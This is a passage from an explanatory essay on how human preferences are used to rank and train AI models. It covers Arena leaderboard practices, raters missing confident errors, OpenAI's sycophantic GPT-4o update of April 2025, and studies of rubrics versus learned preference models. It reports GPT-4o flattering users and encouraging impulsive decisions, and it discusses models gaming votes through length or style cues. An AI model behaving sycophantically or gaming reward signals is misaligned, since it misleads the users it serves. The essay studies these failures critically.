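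New votes correct for luck, but not for a style that voters like. If one of the 27 versions wins because it uses more emojis, it will keep winning after release. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and they scored 1059 and 1097. Arena considers it a benefit that companies can find their best model this way, but that depends on whether voters prefer the better answers. A company that tests many versions and keeps the voters' favorite is optimizing against the voters, much as Gao and colleagues optimized against a reward model by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses.

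Companies can also train on the requests visitors type into Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena requests, with limited benefits elsewhere. Arena pointed out that an AI system judged this test, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have responded.

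Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Arena had published its policy in March 2024. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies had not addressed companies choosing their best score.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million. It still fits a Bradley–Terry model, and its published code can correct for style.

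Companies may still test several versions privately. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a score. A score based on votes from before the model's release remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

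The leaderboard once gave each model the best rank its margin of error allowed, which favored new models with few votes. LMArena switched to ranking models by score alone, while also showing the best and worst ranks the margins allow. Suppose three models score 1500, 1495 and 1470, each with a margin of 10 points. The second model's score could be anywhere from 1485 to 1505. That range overlaps with the first model's range but not the third's, so the second model's rank is 2 and its possible ranks are 1 to 2.

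In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also began ranking models with reward models built from millions of users' preferences. Arena can score new models this way without waiting for votes, but a reward model that predicts voters well will also reproduce their preference for long answers.

The leaderboard is still influential, but not everyone trusts it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* calls it a widely cited measure of quality and argues that voters have become harder to please. Higher standards don't necessarily change the ranking, because voters apply them to both answers. Surge AI's criticism is more damaging. The company, a data supplier with a commercial interest in the question, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Arena has since started adjusting its text and search scores for factual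 accuracy.

### Errors in a confident voice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested one reason why raters miss such errors. They had language models answer requests with varying degrees of assertiveness, and asked crowd workers to mark several kinds of fault, including factual errors. The crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than experts did, and the gap was larger when the answers were assertive.

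Voters can weigh a false statement only if they notice it. Asking raters to score accuracy separately wouldn't remove the effect of tone, because here tone changed the accuracy scores themselves. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would make their errors harder to notice.

Raters may also care too little about errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had people and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reader can see at once that an answer is short, but may have to look up a date to find that it is wrong. Processing fluency, the ease with which people take in text, may add to the problem if it makes smooth prose seem truer.

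### Experts with less than a minute

Replacing the public with experts may not be enough. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 researchers from nine fields to compare AI-written literature surveys, which summarize the research on a topic. The researchers all had doctorates or were completing them. They made 1,100 comparisons, scored separately for outline, content and references.

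An expert who preferred one survey's outline also preferred its content 69.4% of the time. Preferences for content and references matched only 55.6% of the time. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that headings and section titles partly influenced the experts' judgments of content.

They didn't test this by changing the headings, and there is an innocent explanation. A system that organizes a subject well may also explain it well, so the survey with the better outline should often have the better content too, even to a judge who ignores headings. Guo and colleagues suggest hiding everything except the content. If experts then choose differently between the same two surveys, the headings must have affected their original choice.

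Guo and colleagues also put the experts' total workload at about 14 hours, or less than 50 seconds per comparison. Human-written surveys in these fields typically run to more than 10,000 words, so nobody could have read two documents of that length in the time. The experts had to rely on what they could see quickly, such as headings, which are designed for skimming. The findings therefore apply to hurried experts, and can't show how much headings would influence experts who had time to read the documents.

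### An update that users liked

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had both public approval and expert testers' judgments to consider, and the two conflicted. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training and the launch decision in more detail.

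OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

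An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 6 points and a flattering one 4, while users' feedback gives the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If feedback makes up 10% of the score, the honest reply wins 5.9 to 4.5. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply wins 6.0 to 5.6. The two replies tie when feedback makes up a third, so a modest change in the weights can change which reply training encourages.

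OpenAI then ran its standard tests of ability and behavior on the update, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal, however, because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up, such a test will show an improvement no matter how the model earns them. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but flattery could raise those too. A man who asks whether to confront his brother may enjoy being told he is right and click thumbs-up long before he finds out whether the advice was good.

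### The testers who thought it slightly off

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff also talk to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, but they also rely on judgment and taste. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy this time. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

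The update had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of these impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had misled OpenAI before the launch, but it helped reveal the problem afterwards, when many more people were using the model and could complain in their own words.

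OpenAI then said that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first account thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

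The testers noticed that something was wrong before they could say what it was, like the fire officer who ordered his crew out of a burning house. They had probably used earlier versions enough to notice a change, and their job was to look for faults, whereas a user who wants reassurance has little reason to give a sycophantic answer a low rating.

But the fault could be put into words. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it. With such a test, the company might not have needed to choose between its users' approval and its testers' impressions.

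### How often testers are uneasy

We know about these testers' unease because the launch went badly, and OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an account of similar unease about a harmless update. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about the others, or how many testers had no doubts about this one.

Suppose a company makes 20 updates, two of them bad, and its testers are uneasy about both bad ones and six good ones. They have caught every bad update, but six of their eight alarms are false. Blocking all eight updates would be worthwhile if a bad update did more harm than three unnecessary delays. If the testers were uneasy about nearly every update, the company would learn almost nothing from their doubts, even though the testers would still have been right about GPT-4o.

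OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also provisional, because the company changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison in which it retrained the model with only the thumbs-up signal removed. To find out how far to trust its testers, OpenAI could have each of them record a verdict and a confidence level before every launch, and later compare those verdicts with the problems that emerged. It would also have to examine some of the updates it had blocked.

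## Measuring how much of a preference can be written down

OpenAI's testers could say only that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, although the company's Model Spec already described the fault. Usually nobody knows how much of a judgment can be written down, because when written criteria fail to reproduce a verdict, the cause might be tacit knowledge or just noise. Training a model directly on the verdicts helps separate the two, because noise in old verdicts doesn't help predict new ones. If the model predicts new verdicts better than the criteria do, it has probably learned a pattern that the criteria leave out, though this could still be a superficial feature that correlates with the verdicts.

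Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgments, and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. They looked up what had happened to each text, such as whether a project had merged a piece of code, a jury had given a paper a prize, or readers had upvoted a joke. They did this instead of asking people to compare texts, partly because people who know they are being studied tend to favor reasons they can state.

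### Programs, criteria and a trained model

One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and readers vote on it. The team built three predictors of which stories would do well:

- The first used only programs, which computed things like how a story's paragraphs were arranged.
- The second added criteria in words, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each story on each criterion, and another model learned to combine the scores.
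- The third, which the team calls the full model, was a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned directly from the stories and their votes. The team also trained a version that received the criterion scores, and used whichever version did better.

They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen popular story higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

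The programs reached .609, the stated criteria (including the programs) .665, and the full model .792. The difference between the last two figures, .127, is the articulability gap. To compare tasks, the team calculated what share of the full model's advantage over guessing the stated criteria achieved:

articulable share = (AUC of stated criteria − .5) / (AUC of full model − .5)

For story upvotes this is .165 / .292, or 57%. The programs alone achieved 37%.

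The 57% is a share of what the full model could predict, not of everything readers liked, and the full model can miss a lot. On acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it had an AUC of .777, while the average recommendation of a random half of a paper's reviewers had an AUC of .881. But the reviewers could read the whole paper, while the model saw only the abstract and some details about the paper.

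### The search for missing criteria

A large gap might only mean that the researchers had overlooked some good criteria, so they used four automatic methods to look for more. One method repeatedly showed a language model the texts that the existing criteria had misjudged and asked it to propose new ones. For stories, the AUC was .607 with eight criteria and .665 with 144, by which point it was rising very slowly.

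To estimate how much the search had still missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If many of the latest proposals are new, many more criteria probably remain. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round that nobody had made before, and G the improvement in AUC from the search so far. Then

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

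For stories, G was .015 and μ was .367, so undiscovered criteria should add no more than .009. The formula assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The .009 excludes the team's allowance for a rare, valuable criterion that breaks this pattern.

In a footnote, Spangher and colleagues write that the limit held at all 30 points where they tested it against later rounds of the search. But their appendix lists only 18 clear successes, with most of the failures in early rounds. A comparison with other teams' methods is more worrying. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria found by three published methods to their own, the AUC for stories rose from .665 to .703, a gain about four times the formula's limit. Gains also exceeded the limit on nine of the other twelve tasks.

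They responded by calculating a more generous upper limit on how well stated criteria could do. It includes the other methods' criteria where these helped, plus the allowance for undiscovered ones. This reduced the average unexplained share across the thirteen tasks from 38% to 21%. The full model still did better on most tasks, but it tied on one and did slightly worse on another.

### Choppy paragraphs and other cues

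The full model could also have an unfair advantage, because it learns anything that predicts votes, including cues unrelated to quality. To look for such cues, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of a text and tested whether a supposed measure of quality still predicted its success. If it did, the measure was probably responding to vocabulary or length. They also checked whether a feature still predicted success among texts of similar length or date, and asked a language model whether each feature measured the quality of the work or how the work had been collected and selected.

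To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but described it as "typographic closure after the punchline", and the procedure caught this criterion.

Real cues are harder to classify. For stories, the team declared 70 features spurious, including choppy paragraphs, blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. But a reader may enjoy the pace that short paragraphs create, and one of the team's strongest programs for stories used paragraph structure to estimate the shape of the plot. No statistic can settle whether such a feature is part of what the community values, as the team acknowledges, so someone first has to decide what counts as quality.

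When they removed from the full model's scores whatever these 70 cues could predict, its AUC for stories fell from .792 to .73, which they describe as a lower bound. Measured against .73, the articulable share is about 72%, or 70% using the more exact .737 in their appendix. The 57% they report, like their other shares, is measured against .792.

| Articulable share for story upvotes | Full model as trained (.792) | After subtracting spurious cues (.737) |
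|---|---|---|
| The team's own criteria (.665) | 57% | 70% |
| Other methods' criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones (.712) | 73% | 89% |

The 89% is probably too high. Subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality if better stories tend to be longer, and the .712 includes criteria that nobody has found. In another test, the team gave a predictor both the stated criteria and the spurious cues. Adding the full model's score still raised the AUC by .099, so the full model had learned something about popular stories that neither list contained. But 57% looks like a low estimate of how much people could state.

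The evidence is weaker for most other tasks. Of the thirteen tasks where the team subtracted spurious cues, the full model stayed ahead of the stated criteria in only three. The team considers the other ten uninformative because the subtraction is so severe. In three tasks, shuffled cues with no real connection to the texts produced between 42% and 73% of the fall in AUC. Statistical noise therefore accounted for much of the fall. That is a good reason not to count those ten tasks as evidence against a gap, but they aren't evidence for one either.

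### Jokes, prizes and votes

The team calculated gaps for 28 of the 42 tasks, using the full model's original scores. A few of them show the range:

| Task | Programs | Stated criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
| Citations of conference papers | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Conference papers chosen for talks or spotlights | .531 | .589 | .639 | 64% |
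| Joke upvotes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | .591 | .632 | .644 | 92% |
| News stories placed prominently on a homepage | .643 | .729 | .740 | 95% |

Fiction and academic peer review had the largest gaps. But stated criteria also missed up to 26% of what the full model predicted in mathematics and up to 28% in coding, though AI companies often treat both as fields where programs can check the answer. Programs that checked mathematical correctness barely predicted which answers the person asking would accept, perhaps because most of the competing answers were correct.

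Spangher and colleagues expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but stated criteria captured about 85% of what their full model could predict about joke upvotes. One of the two strongest criteria was whether a joke misdirects the listener before a reveal, which people could use to analyze a joke. The other was how likely the joke was to go viral. Judging that is close to predicting the votes, which a language model may do well without anyone learning what makes the joke funny.

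The same problem affects every criterion in the study. "Articulable" here means that a language model can apply the words successfully, and the model draws on what it learned from millions of other texts. A beginner given the same list might do much worse. The chick-sexing instructions passed a stricter test, because people who knew nothing about chicks could follow them after a minute's reading.

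Stated criteria captured more of experts' selections than of crowd votes. At the conference, the criteria achieved 64% of the full model's advantage over guessing in predicting talks and spotlights, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. But the experts' selections were also harder to predict: the full model's advantage was only .139 for talks and spotlights, compared with .388 for citations. For a list of the year's best very short stories, the team found no gap between the criteria and the full model, but neither predicted well, and the team had fewer than 1,600 stories. With more stories, the full model might have learned more of the editors' taste.

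The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of .46 across the 28 tasks. The team connects this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds in shared customs that change too often for anyone to write down. Another possibility is that a trained model can learn more from a vote by thousands of people, which contains less individual noise than one editor's choice. These explanations are hard to separate with the team's data because crowds and editors also judged for different purposes.

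To find out what the criteria had missed, two people read 50 texts per task that scored high with the full model but low on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, an unexpected turn or a new idea. They could name these qualities but found them hard to describe further, and turning their observations into criteria closed little of the gap.

### Each model's favorites

A writing system trained to satisfy stated criteria might neglect whatever the criteria leave out. Spangher and colleagues looked for signs of this in how the criteria model and the full model ranked machine-written texts. For each prompt, they had three language models write responses under six kinds of instruction, such as to write casually or to aim for literary polish. They mixed these with human responses and had each of the two predictors rank the whole pool.

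The full model's top-scoring response ranked at about the 70th percentile under the criteria model, while the criteria model's top-scoring response ranked at only about the 60th under the full model. A response picked at random would average about the 50th. The team's explanation is that the full model has learned most of what the criteria measure, so its top responses usually satisfy them, while the criteria model can't account for qualities missing from its list.

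For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice. The scene was half dialogue and got full marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite scores. Each model ranked the other's first choice about tenth out of 22. The team had declared dialogue punctuation a spurious cue for stories, so the full model's choice may partly reflect that cue rather than better judgment of voice.

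Nobody judged these generated texts, so the test shows how the two models differ but not which one judges quality better. The team did have human verdicts for existing texts. When the two models chose different papers from the same group, the full model chose the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria model did. For stories, the ratio was only 1.5. The team left an actual training experiment to later work.

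### What the gap measures

Upvotes, like citations, are an imperfect measure of quality. A story may do well because its author posted it at a busy time, and predicting such effects raises the full model's score unless the team has found and removed the relevant cue. The team also couldn't separate shared preferences from differences between individual readers, because most of the data gives only vote totals.

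The models were small by 2026 standards, and larger ones could narrow or widen the gap. A stronger judge might narrow it by applying the written criteria better. Among five judges tested on stories, the AUC rose from .619 with the weakest to .660 with Gemma-4-31B. A larger full model, or one trained on more data, might widen the gap by finding more that the criteria miss. The full model read only about the first 4,000 characters of a story, so it never saw the ending of a longer one, and the team trained it only once per task. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an editor who has spent years choosing stories might supply criteria that the automatic search didn't find.

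Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out, one at a time, explanations other than tacit knowledge, and they call what remains a gap. They don't claim that this gap measures tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They recommend measuring the gap before relying on rubrics, and consider leaving a task to people when training can't close it.

### Turning comparisons into rubrics

Some engineers nevertheless train systems on written criteria, even for work whose quality nobody can check mechanically. A language model scores each output on a rubric, and the training algorithm uses the total as its reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 methods that use checklists this way, one by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues and the other by Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues, in "Checklists are better than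 reward models for aligning language models". According to Lv and colleagues, neither group tested its method on tasks like writing long research reports, where there is no reference answer.

A general rubric for such reports misses what matters for a particular question, and paying experts to write a rubric for every question is expensive. Lv and colleagues therefore trained a model to write these rubrics and used people's comparisons to check whether the rubrics worked.

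They began with more than 5,000 research questions and two reports on each, having discarded the weaker reports so that the remaining pairs would be close in quality. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared the reports. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The rubric writer produced several rubrics for a question, each a list of weighted criteria. A language model scored both reports on every criterion, and a report's total was the weighted average of its scores. A rubric earned +1 if the report people preferred had the higher total, and −1 if it didn't.

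Suppose that a rubric for a question about two drugs has three criteria, and people preferred report A.

| Criterion | Report A | Report B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the drugs' side effects | .8 | .6 | 5 | 7 |
| Cites relevant trials | .6 | .8 | 3 | 2 |
| Reads easily | .5 | .9 | 2 | 1 |

With the first weights, A gets .68 and B gets .72, so the rubric earns −1. With the second weights, A gets .73 and B gets .67, so it earns +1. Over many questions, the rubric writer learns which criteria and weights tend to match people's choices, without anyone explaining those choices. A second reward came from a language model that judged whether the rubric was coherent, relevant and complete. The writer also lost a point if its rubric was in the wrong format.

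On comparisons held back from training, the learned rubrics distinguished the preferred reports better than general rubrics or rubrics from models without this training. Research systems trained with the learned rubrics as rewards also improved substantially on a public benchmark. But language models score that benchmark on qualities such as depth and readability, so the improvement doesn't show that people would prefer the new reports. The comparison with other rubrics also doesn't show how much of the experts' preference the learned rubrics capture. Measuring that would require comparing them with a model trained directly on the same choices, as the study of stories did.

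Short rubrics can also do well. Spangher and colleagues reconstructed a recent method in which a language model repeatedly revises its instructions for writing a rubric. Its eight criteria reached an AUC of .678 on joke upvotes, compared with .689 for 74 of the team's own. The revisions didn't help, because they widened the difference in scores between popular and unpopular jokes in the training set but not in new ones. The best rubric came from the first round.

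A rubric that predicts preferences less accurately might still be the better reward. The full model for stories probably got part of its accuracy from cues such as choppy paragraphs, and a system trained to score well on it could learn to write more of them. A rubric that leaves those cues out wouldn't reward them directly. However, a rubric learned from comparisons can describe a surface feature as if it were a mark of quality. If the experts preferred longer reports, the criterion "covers the subject thoroughly" would match their choices and reward length in training. To find out which reward works better, researchers would have to train systems with each and have people judge the results, including some pairs in which the longer report is worse.

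### Keeping popularity out of the answer key

Even a perfect prediction of upvotes would show only what was popular. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes TasteBench, a test that separates expert judgment from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. At least three experts compare two items, such as posters or book covers, for craft, coherence and fit with their purpose. The experts don't see engagement figures, and only their verdicts count as correct answers. Developers may still use engagement data for training or analysis.

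The proposal includes a useful check, which is to train a model to predict engagement and then test how well it predicts the experts' choices. If it predicted likes accurately but the experts' choices poorly, that would be evidence that engagement and expert judgment differ. Wu and colleagues, at the company Chance AI, haven't run this check. Their first trial contained no engagement data, so it doesn't show whether separating the two works.

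The trial showed how easily a test of taste can measure something else. All three experts agreed on 247 of the 250 pairs. But the better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have been right that often without looking at either. Another program got 91.2% by reading clues in the filenames. The researchers can fix these mistakes by randomizing the order and renaming the files, but that wouldn't make the pairs harder. Even with the order randomized, all five AI models got every pair right for books, brands and technology. The models differed only on the pictures, where they scored from about 84% to 91%.

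Harder pairs would create another problem, because the rules exclude any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree. This makes the answer key more stable but removes some of the cases where taste is most in dispute. The rule could not exclude any pairs in this trial, because when three experts choose between two items, at least two of them always agree.

The conference papers in the larger study offer some evidence that expert selection and popularity differ. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria that best predicted citations differed from those that best predicted prizes, and the two rankings of criteria correlated at only .47. To make this distinction properly, TasteBench would need pairs in which the experts prefer one poster and the public prefers the other.
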